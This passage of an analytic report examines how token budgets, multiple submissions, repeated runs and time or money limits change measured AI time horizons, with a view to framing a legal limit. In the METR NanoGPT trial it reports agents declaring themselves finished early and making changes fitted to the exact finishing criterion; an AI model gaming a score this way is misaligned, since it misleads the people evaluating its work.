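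The exponent could be too low. A task that needs more than 50 million tokens cannot be solved in a test capped at 50 million, so the long tasks among the successful runs are the ones that happened to need relatively few tokens. AISI's own summary also implies a higher exponent. It gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. With an exponent of 1.0, going from a one-hour task to a 40-hour week would multiply the tokens by only 40, and a thousandfold increase would need an exponent of nearly 1.9.

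Individual tasks vary even more. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares token use with expert time estimates on 500 software repairs and finds a weak link (a rank correlation of 0.32). About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Nearly all the tasks take a person less than four hours, so token use could still rise clearly with task length over a range from minutes to days. But a tester would have to run a particular 10-hour task to find out whether it needs 5 million tokens or 50 million.

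Extra tokens do not help every model with a long task. McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models levelled off on The Last Ones within the token budgets tested. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, appeared to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the steps. AISI later saw the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reach step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and then stall at step 11. AISI noted that a stall does not show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

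### How much horizon twenty times the tokens buys

The July figures give a rough exchange rate between tokens and horizon. At the frontier, the horizon grew by a factor of 7 (2 hours to 14) while the budget grew by a factor of 20. Economists call the ratio of the logarithms an elasticity:

ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 1.95 / 3.00 ≈ 0.65

At this rate, each doubling of the token budget lengthens the horizon by about 57%. Lengthening the horizon tenfold takes about 35 times as many tokens (10^(1/0.65)). A frontier model with a measured horizon of two hours at 2.5 million tokens would cross a four-hour legal limit at about 7 million tokens.

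This figure is lower than the power law alone would imply. If the models failed only for lack of tokens, the elasticity would be 1/α, or between 1.0 and 1.4, and twenty times the tokens would have lengthened the horizon at least twentyfold. The figure is presumably lower because the models could not do some tasks at any of these budgets.

The estimate is very rough because AISI rounded both horizons. If the true ratio between them were anywhere from 5 to 10, the elasticity would range from about 0.54 to 0.77, and a tenfold increase in horizon would require from about 70 times the tokens down to 20 times. For the recent model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours, the elasticity is 0.60, so a tenfold increase would require nearly 50 times the tokens. Two points are also too few to show whether the line between them is straight, or to justify extending it past 50 million tokens.

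The one outside check comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm that ran its own study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models in that study had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours with 2 million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary page on the study, reports that rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Five times the tokens therefore gave 3.4 times the horizon, an elasticity of 0.76.

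The Lyptus figure probably overstates the effect of tokens. Rerunning only the failures gives the model a second try at each one, and some of those tries would have succeeded with the original budget. The figure is still useful because a different group, with different tasks and a different reliability level, found an effect of similar size.

### The case for a low cap

AISI knew in May that a cap of 2.5 million tokens understated what models could do, but chose to keep it. Its first reason was that the test suite had become too easy. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate time horizons. The cap kept some tasks hard enough to show where success began to fall.

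AISI's other reason for the cap was to make results comparable, so that it could track progress since late 2024. If a tester raises the budget with each new generation of models, it cannot tell whether higher scores come from better models or larger budgets. With the common cap, AISI estimated in February that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, even with the cap.

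Comparability is a good reason to publish a capped figure, but a common cap does not treat all models alike. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide range, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. The first reason, keeping an easy test from saturating, has little force for a legal limit. Such a cap lowers the score of every model, including one that would exceed the limit with more tokens, so it is better to use a harder test.

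AISI has been building harder tests, and models have been solving them quickly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that both models solved a simulated network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. But results from a single simulated network cannot give a time horizon.

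The institute now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve has stopped rising with more compute. METR's plateau check is similar, but it uses an average across the whole task suite, which barely changes when a model improves on the longest tasks. The institute's measure has an advantage for a limit on time horizons because it rises whenever a larger budget lets the model solve a harder task.

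These results may depend a lot on the kind of task. AISI thinks that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own progress, and an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) supports this within cybersecurity by working out what completed runs would have scored under smaller budgets. On Cybench, a set of attack tasks, success rose with both money and tokens. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive work in a security operations centre, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at a lower cost than some lower-scoring models, and extra spending brought no meaningful improvement.

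## More tokens, more submissions, more runs: a comparison across seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues added five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge to AISI's two cyber benchmarks to see how far the effect of larger token budgets extends beyond cybersecurity. Larger budgets raised scores a lot on some of the five new benchmarks and barely at all on others. Letting a model submit several answers raised scores on all five. Splitting the tokens among several runs also helped, but often only slightly, and newer models gained less from it. A law that fixed the token budget but not the number of submissions or runs would therefore leave a model's time horizon largely open to dispute.

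### Six models and five new benchmarks

The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Three of the benchmarks give the model a computer. TerminalBench 2.0 contains jobs done through typed commands, SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software projects, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. The other two are sets of questions that the model answers without tools. HealthBench Hard covers medicine and is marked using checklists written by physicians, and Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many disciplines. McFadyen and colleagues left out the exam's multiple-choice questions because a model with many submissions could guess the right option.

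Each model did ten runs of each task, five under each of two conditions. In one, the reply to every answer was "Your answer has been saved", and the model carried on working. In the other, the scaffold reported whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the run at the first fully correct one. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. If it submitted three or more in a row, a second model compared them and ended the run if they all meant the same thing. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million per run and covered input, output and reasoning. The scaffold summarised the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

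The study reports success rates, not time horizons, but METR's curve can roughly convert one to the other. With the slope calculated earlier for GPT-5, a rise in success from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 65%.

### What larger budgets added

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared success at the usual budget in published tests with success at their own, larger cap. The last column below divides each gain by the logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew.

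| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
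| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small, but the token budget rose by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in the budget, success rose nearly as fast there as on FrontierMath. The baseline of 7.3 million tokens also corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows 15 minutes. The gain would probably be larger if measured from the limits most tasks have. The small gain therefore does not show that more tokens no longer help on software tasks in general.

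SWE-Bench Pro is a better example of a flat curve, since 14 million extra tokens per run raised the score by only 0.3 points. This agrees with METR's finding that quadrupling the budget barely changed the horizon of Opus 4.5 on mostly software tasks. On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget also raised the score by only 0.3 points, perhaps because extra tokens don't supply medical knowledge that a model lacks.

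These curves may be flat partly because many runs ended early. Without feedback, 92% of the runs on SWE-Bench Pro and all runs on HealthBench stopped with tokens left over because the model kept repeating its answer. The results also vary a lot around the averages. The paper reports a FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points plus or minus 11.0, from only 12 problems.

### Turning turns and minutes into tokens

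Testers state their limits in different units, so McFadyen and colleagues converted some of the usual budgets to tokens. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns. For each of their own runs, they noted how many tokens the model had used when the published limit would have stopped it. They averaged these counts for each model and took the median across models.

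By this method, the time limits came to between 0.93 million and 7.3 million tokens, and the turn limits to between 0.47 million and 16 million. A twentyfold increase in minutes therefore corresponded to about eight times the tokens, and a fivefold increase in turns to about 34 times. Tokens presumably rose so steeply with turns because the model re-reads a longer record at every turn. A statute that raised a turn limit from 50 to 250 would therefore allow much more than five times the tokens.

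The conversion is also specific to these six models. A model that writes more per turn uses more tokens within the same turn limit, and a model on faster hardware generates more tokens in the same number of minutes. A regulator who wanted limits in different units to stay equivalent would have to redo the conversion for each new generation of models.

Most published results don't give enough information for a comparison. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, developers' reports and leaderboards that gave results on the benchmarks. Of these, 69% did not state a token limit, 77% a time limit and 93% a turn limit, while 56% did not state the number of runs per task and nearly half did not state the number of submissions.

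A stated limit can need explaining too. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, gives models a hard limit of a million tokens but forces them to submit an answer once they reach 660,000, so that a model with a good answer does not fail because it has not submitted it. A tester who copied the million-token limit without the forced submission would be running a different test.

### A numerical test for a plateau

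McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a curve had levelled off by the same test as on the cyber tasks, which compares success at the full cap with success at half of it:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the success rate in per cent. A curve counts as flat if g is below 1, meaning the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points.

On TerminalBench all six models were still improving by this test, and on HealthBench all six had levelled off within the usual budget. On FrontierMath the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of the later ones. On Humanity's Last Exam five of the six models levelled off without feedback on whether their answers were right, but only four did with it. A legal test that required "a plateau" would therefore give different results for at least one model depending on whether it received feedback.

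The threshold is as lenient here as on the cyber tasks. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, two additional successes in the last doubling are enough for a curve to count as rising, and on FrontierMath one is enough. This probably explains the odd result on SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. The threshold is adequate as a descriptive convention, which is how the researchers used it, but a company facing a ban could fairly argue that the result was largely a matter of chance.

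### Several answers in one run

The scores so far count a run as a success if any of its answers was right. The next table gives the models' scores on their first answer, at the end of a long run, and when the same number of tokens is split among ten shorter runs. The first column is the paper's final scores minus its gains.

| Benchmark | First answer only | Best answer in one long run | Best of ten short runs, same total tokens |
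|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 56% | 63% | 65% |
| TerminalBench | 55% | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| HealthBench | 36% | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24% | 42% | 61% |

Repeated submissions added between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 (Humanity's Last Exam). These gains overlap with those from larger budgets, because they come from the same runs and each new answer uses tokens. But the two effects are easy to separate on SWE-Bench Pro, where almost doubling the token budget added 0.3 points and counting later answers as well as the first added 14. If SWE-Bench Pro had the same slope as METR's tasks, the 14-point gain would roughly double the 50% horizon. A statute that specified the token budget but not the number of submissions would omit the condition that matters more for this kind of work.

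On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the models got 90% of the gain within three or four submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam they needed 12 or 13, because each answer is short and the model can try another.

Telling the model whether it was right helped most on that exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. A model without tools has few other ways to detect a wrong answer. On SWE-Bench Pro the figures were 16 and 13. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded, but on TerminalBench models got 90% of their gain within five submissions with feedback and needed up to 14 without it.

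Counting the best answer is also generous because a person who gives a model a job usually receives its final answer, and a model can replace a good answer with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs without feedback by a single fixed answer, either the first or the last, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. Their main curves can't show this decline because they record the best answer so far, which never gets worse.

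### One long run or ten short ones

To compare long runs with short ones fairly, the researchers fixed the total number of tokens at B, gave each of k runs B/k tokens, and counted the task as solved if any run succeeded. On TerminalBench, pass@1 is the success rate of one run with 10 million tokens, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten runs with a million tokens each succeeds.

At the full budgets, ten short runs beat one long run on average on every benchmark, but the gains varied widely. Success rose by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 points on HealthBench, where starting over repeats little work. It rose by 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 points on each of SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, where each new run has to explore the files or the problem again.

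There are two reasons to doubt the HealthBench figure. First, the benchmark awards marks on a scale, so McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if its best mark was above the median, which puts the single-run rate near 50% regardless of the models' ability. Second, the marks came from an AI judge that made errors. Two stronger models re-marked a sample of answers, and where they agreed, the judge's mark was more than 0.2 too high on 17% of answers and more than 0.2 too low on 18%. The researchers argue that errors in both directions cancel out. They do in an average, but the best of ten marks tends to be one that the judge set too high, so part of the 28 points may come from marking errors.

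Splitting the token budget across several runs helps only once each run is long enough to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs beat one long run only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, or 2.3 to 3 million per run. The crossover came at a total of 9 to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath and 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench. AISI's cyber results suggest the same for long tasks, which seem to need a minimum number of tokens however capable the model is.

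On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from ten short runs than older models did. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The researchers' breakdown of progress between generations suggests why: newer models solved more tasks, and solved the ones within their reach more consistently, but their token savings were uneven. A second attempt rarely changes the result on a task the model nearly always solves, and if the remaining tasks are hard, a tenth of the tokens may be too few to solve them. The trend is tentative because it covers only six models, but it suggests that a future tester who has to choose should use a fixed budget for longer runs rather than more of them.

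An actual user with enough money can make ten runs with the full budget for each, so a tester who wants to know what that user could achieve needs a different calculation.

### The arithmetic of five full runs

Suppose a user gives GPT-5 five full runs at every task and has a perfect checker, one that always recognises a correct result. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one succeeds is

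pass@5 = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

This reaches 50% when p is 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or about 0.129. The 50% horizon with five runs is therefore the length of task at which a single run succeeds 12.9% of the time. METR's formula for the horizon at any reliability then gives

137 minutes × (1/0.129 − 1)^(1/0.81) ≈ 1,440 minutes

or about 24 hours, more than ten times the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured with single runs. This uses the lower of the two slopes given earlier for GPT-5, and the higher one, 0.83, gives about 23 hours.

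This answer is far too high, because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard for the model. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out the general formula, which gives every task its own chance of success, p_i, and takes the average only after the runs have been made:

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − p_i)^k

Extra runs don't help on tasks that the model always or never solves. Putting the average chance into the simple formula ignores this, so it can only overstate the result. The simple formula is exact only if every task has the same chance.

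GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. Its pass@5 there is therefore only about 0.66, as worked out earlier, rather than the 0.97 it would be if every task had the same chance of success. If the curve for five runs has the same slope as the curve for one, the horizon rises to about 5 hours. Even unlimited runs would raise it only to about 5.4 hours, because the never-solved third would stay unsolved.

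That is still more than double the single-run figure. Under the hypothetical four-hour limit, GPT-5 would comply if the tester averaged its runs and exceed the limit if the tester kept the best of five. The same holds with the newer estimate of 214 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which becomes almost eight hours when multiplied by the same factor.

The reliability of the 5-hour figure depends on the tasks that GPT-5 "never" solved. METR now runs each task six times, and a model with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail all six runs about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If GPT-5 had a 10% chance per run on the third of tasks it never solved, pass@5 would be about 0.79 and the horizon about 12 hours. Settling the question would take many more runs on the tasks that the model appears unable to do.

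A statistical model fitted to ordinary test results will not settle how much repeated runs help either. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) includes an alternative model in which tasks of the same length differ in their chance of success, but with a variance only a tenth of the largest possible. Under that assumption, five runs would raise a 50% success rate to 93%. The split into thirds implies a variance of about two-thirds of the largest possible. The model was reasonable for its purpose, which was to check how much the fitted horizon depends on the choice of curve, but it would badly overstate the gain from repeated runs.

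The best direct evidence on never-solved tasks comes from mathematics. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reported 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems, with up to a million tokens per run. A single run solved 29% of the problems, and the 32 runs together solved 46%. If the runs had been independent and the problems equally hard, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them.

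The gains also shrank steadily. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, and going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. About 167 problems remained unsolved after GPT-5's first eight runs, and it solved only 11 of them in the next 24 runs. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no model had solved in any run and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, all of which failed. These results make a 10% chance of success on most of the never-solved tasks look unlikely, at least in mathematics, and favour a figure nearer 5 hours than 12.

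Changing the tools led to more newly solved problems than repeating runs did. Those 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run in Epoch AI's collection had solved. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only system there with a web search tool, solved 14 such problems. A tester who pays for many repeated runs in a poor scaffold could still miss much of what the model can do.

Software may have more tasks that a model can solve only rarely. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on 300 repairs to real software. The model solved 15.9% of them with one run per task, 29.6% with five runs and 56% with 250. The simple formula, which assumes independent runs on equally hard tasks, predicts 58% after only five runs, so it fails here as well. But the success rate was still rising well beyond the number of runs at which GPT-5's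 had nearly levelled off on FrontierMath.

The difference depends on how many tasks have a small but real chance of success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that success rates follow a power law in the number of runs if and only if the tasks' chances of success in a single run, p_i, follow a power law near zero. In the simplest case, where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k runs is 1/(k + 1), so it falls to 17% after five runs and takes about twice as many runs in total to halve again. If a third of the tasks have no chance of success, the success rate cannot exceed two-thirds.

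### Picking the right run

All of this assumes that somebody can tell which run succeeded. In tests by Brown and colleagues on a set of mathematics word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the problems at least once in 100 tries and 98.4% in 10,000. But when the researchers chose one answer by majority vote, or with a second model that scored the candidates, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The selection methods they tried stopped improving at around 100 tries. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts, because the wrong answers outvote it.

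Software tests and computer-checked proofs avoid this problem. In 2024 the DeepSeek model could use 250 runs to raise its score because each project came with tests that a program could run. With five runs per task, it also solved more than the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, at about a fifth of the cost. With repeated runs and automatic checking, a model that tests below a legal limit could outperform one that tests above it.

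In mathematics, Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark asks for formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives a default budget of $300 per problem, and with such a checker a user can spend it on as many attempts as it will buy. In hacking, a working exploit likewise shows that an attempt succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues consider telling a model whether it was right most realistic where such checks already exist, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. A legislature would have good reason to count the best of several runs if it were mainly worried about attacks on computer systems, but less reason if it were worried about, say, unsupervised business decisions.

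The more attempts a tester allows, the more likely a checker is to accept a wrong answer. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability f, the chance that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is 1 − (1 − f)^N. The AI judge that marked Humanity's Last Exam for McFadyen and colleagues accepted one wrong answer out of 2,186. At that rate, the chance would be at most about 0.5% after ten wrong answers and 5% after a hundred. With an error rate of 1%, it would be 10% and 63%. Ordinary software tests can easily be that unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the tasks in their software benchmark had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code. So a tester who allows many runs or submissions needs a more reliable checker than one who allows a single try.

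Open-ended work has become easier to check, though it is hard to say by how much. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model choose among the answers submitted without feedback. On some benchmarks, its choices closed much of the gap between the last answer and the best one. The selection methods of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what a user could do with a current model as the judge.

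METR found in follow-up work that AI agents perform substantially worse when the scoring covers the whole result instead of only what an algorithm can check, so passing a test doesn't mean the job is done. When an algorithm can't fully check the work, a user who makes five runs has five results to read, and the time a skilled person spends choosing between them reduces the time saved by using the model.

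## Budgets matched to what a person would cost

A law could allow an AI system the hours or the money that a skilled person would need for the same task, rather than a fixed number of tokens. A ten-hour task would then get ten times the budget of a one-hour task. Equal hours make a poor limit because the work a model does in an hour depends on who hosts it and how many copies run at once. Equal money is closer to what a real user could do, and it allows far more than most current tests do. But prices keep changing, and the company that sells the model sets them.

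As a formula, the money rule is

B(t) = w × t

Here t is the human time of the task, w is a skilled person's hourly cost, and B is the most the system may spend. At $150 an hour, the budget for a four-hour task is $600. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices as $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens. In the earlier illustration of context compaction, 50 million tokens (AISI's larger budget) lasted about 750 turns of 1,000 new tokens each. At these prices, that run would cost about $46 even if the model wrote all the new text, so $600 would pay for 13 such runs.

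### Equal hours

METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning, gave people and AI agents equal wall-clock time. The agents did better with 2 hours, and the people did better with 32. The agents ran on 2024 models, so the time limit at which people overtook them is long out of date. But in July 2026 METR still thought that on most tasks agents gain quickly at first and then slow down, while people keep improving.

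This design is hard to carry over into law because the amount of work a model does in an hour varies widely. Anthropic sells a "fast mode" that runs the same model, at the same quality, up to 2.5 times faster for a higher price. A four-hour limit would allow up to 2.5 times as many tokens in fast mode, which would lengthen the horizon by about 80%, based on the earlier estimate from AISI's cyber tests. Programmers who use the model through Amazon's Bedrock service can't turn on fast mode in Claude Code, and those who can will drop back to standard speed if they hit a usage limit, possibly in the middle of a task.

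Slow hosting has the opposite effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) examined runs on Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark of command-line tasks that McFadyen and colleagues also used. Delays, timeouts and repeated requests reduced the time models had to solve problems. Running several tests at once also slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs, because the tests shared a network connection. Removing the time and memory limits raised single-run success by 5 to 10 percentage points, with most of the gain coming from a few tasks that kept timing out. With the slope calculated earlier for GPT-5, a gain of that size would lengthen a 50% horizon by roughly a quarter to two-thirds.

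Testers who publish running times tend to warn readers about them. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) advises comparing times only between models run on the same hardware with the same configuration. *AlphaDiana* (2026) included hosting delays, scaffold overhead and tool use in its measured time, and found that accuracy did not rise steadily with running time. A court applying a time limit would have to decide which of these delays to count against the model.

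A time limit also doesn't restrict how many copies of a system work in parallel. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are helper copies that work on parts of a job. A thousand subagents working for four hours put in 4,000 hours, about two years of a person's working time. METR picks tasks that are hard to split up, so a thousand subagents won't do a thousand times the work. Still, a system with many subagents can try more approaches within the same time limit than a system working alone.

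A faster model can't shorten the time its experiments take to run. In METR's NanoGPT tests, described below, a single training run took about 85 seconds, and METR told the agents to confirm a promising idea with eight runs. Eight runs take more than 11 minutes on one machine and about three minutes on four. Two testers with the same model and time limit could therefore get different results because one had rented more processors.

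Time still matters. In some tasks the situation changes while the model thinks, so extra tokens can make performance worse. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) tests models on games played against a live clock. Its version of Snake advances every 667 milliseconds, and small models built for quick decisions mostly answered in time. GPT-6.1 Sol's median response took between 5 and 31 seconds, depending on the type of game. A rule about systems that trade, drive or defend a network would need a time limit, because a correct answer that arrives late is a failure. Speed also matters for attacks, since defenders have longer to notice a break-in that takes a week than one that takes an hour.

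For most other work, a time limit is useful mainly for stopping runs that would never end. Terminal-Bench 4.0 takes this approach. It ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power to find a setting that would not affect the scores, and gave every task the same eight hours. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time.

### Equal money

Money avoids several of these problems. A user who runs a thousand copies pays for a thousand copies, and the bill for rented processors counts alongside the bill for tokens. METR (2026) built a measure on this in July, the expenditure horizon. It is the largest amount of money at which an agent still does at least as well as a person who spends the same:

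E = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Here s_A(x) is the score an agent reaches by spending x dollars, and s_H(x) is the score people reach for the same money. Below E the agent scores higher, and above E people do.

METR presented the measure partly as a way to fix problems with its own time horizon, which marks each attempt as a pass or a fail and does not fully specify what resources the agent or the person may use. METR thinks the incomplete specification matters little if the agent stops improving well before it has cost as much as human labour, but matters more if the agent is still improving at that point.

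METR ran a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware in the least time. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers set 82 successive records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent 142 hours on improvements totaling 9.8%, or a little over 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind the records from the code changes and discussions. Its estimates were too low for the six records METR could check, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. The two methods together suggested about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

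That price could easily be too low. One of the two contributors estimated spending a further 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this time adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average.

Six models then worked on the problem alone, starting from record 78, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 processors for its experiments. The experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The scaffold pushed the agents to keep going because they often declared themselves finished before trying very hard. Afterwards METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that only look faster.

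GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 came next with $2,300 and about 1%. The project's maintainer judged only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's worth merging into the shared code. Some of the rejected changes relied on tricks fitted too closely to the exact finishing criterion.

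At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work and $600 pays for four. All four models that made progress would reach or exceed a hypothetical four-hour limit on this one problem. METR considers the conversion awkward when so much of the money is spent on experiments, and one optimisation problem cannot replace a suite of tasks.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed price of human progress. METR recalculated the horizons with two other prices:

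| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold rise in the human price lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. It also reverses the order of the two models, although METR describes the order as roughly preserved. Most of the change occurs between $1,000 and $2,500. When the human price is low, people overtake the agent before it has found its main improvements. After it finds them, its curve is nearly flat, and the horizon grows roughly in proportion to the human price.

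Running the agent again for another $3,300 would not produce the same gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run has little left to find, while a person can still make progress with other ideas. An agent that starts from code that other agents have already improved will therefore look worse than it is. Record 78 already contained some AI-generated changes, so METR's figures may be slightly low. Starting from an older record created the opposite problem, because some models remembered the improvements that people had made since. METR left those runs out of its results.

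The horizons are also probably out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 spends less time on dead ends, checks its results more reliably, and matches earlier performance in 26% fewer steps on average. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, it scored 30.2%, against 1.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which it describes as well suited to research loops of measuring, trying something and improving. These are mostly Anthropic's own descriptions, but it would be surprising if a $3,300 horizon still held for the best models on sale in December 2026.

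If further progress produces an agent that beats people at every level of spending, the two curves will never cross and the measure will give no finite horizon. METR also warns that the crossing point becomes unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. A budget of w × t would avoid the first problem, because it needs only the human cost of each task, but not the second.

### What a long horizon costs

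Limiting an AI system's budget to what a person would cost would shorten the measured horizons of the best models if they reach their longest horizons only by spending more than that. The limit would hardly matter if they need only a few dollars. Researchers disagree about which is closer to the truth.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), started from a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, showing each model's 50% horizon as a function of the money allowed per attempt. He divided the money by the horizon to get an hourly cost:

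c(B) = B / h(B)

This cost is high for very small budgets, falls to a minimum that Ord calls the sweet spot, and rises again as the horizon levels off. At their sweet spots, Grok 4 cost about $0.40 an hour and OpenAI's o3 about $40, while the people METR hired cost about $120. The models cost much more near their longest horizons. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour for tasks of about 45 minutes and $120 an hour for tasks of two hours. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would fail half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour.

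Ord's GPT-5 figures imply a budget of about $10 per attempt for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.7 while the budget grew by a factor of 25, an elasticity of about 0.31, which is half the elasticity from AISI's cyber tests.

Ord concluded, from evidence he called moderate, that part of METR's trend came from unsustainably high spending on compute, and that practical use would lag further and further behind the published horizons. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, an older and expensive model, and Ord thought the real prices could be several times lower. Some models' scores also jump as their budget runs out, which complicated the analysis because it suggested that the models had been making progress along the apparently flat part of the curve.

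Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published two replies. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates two reasons why AI bills rise. A model may complete longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may use more compute for each hour of human work replaced. Only the second brings AI labour closer to costing more than human labour. Greenblatt expected the cost of a task to rise in step with its length, as it does for people, until a model nears the limit of its ability and extra spending achieves less. Better models would mainly extend the range of task lengths over which cost and length rise together. The charts use made-up numbers, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

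Greenblatt guessed that in some easily checked fields, models past that stretch might need eight times the compute to double their horizon. This is an elasticity of one-third, close to the 0.31 implied by Ord's figures for GPT-5. Greenblatt and Ord agree fairly well about the high-compute end of the curve but differ over how much of AI progress happens there.

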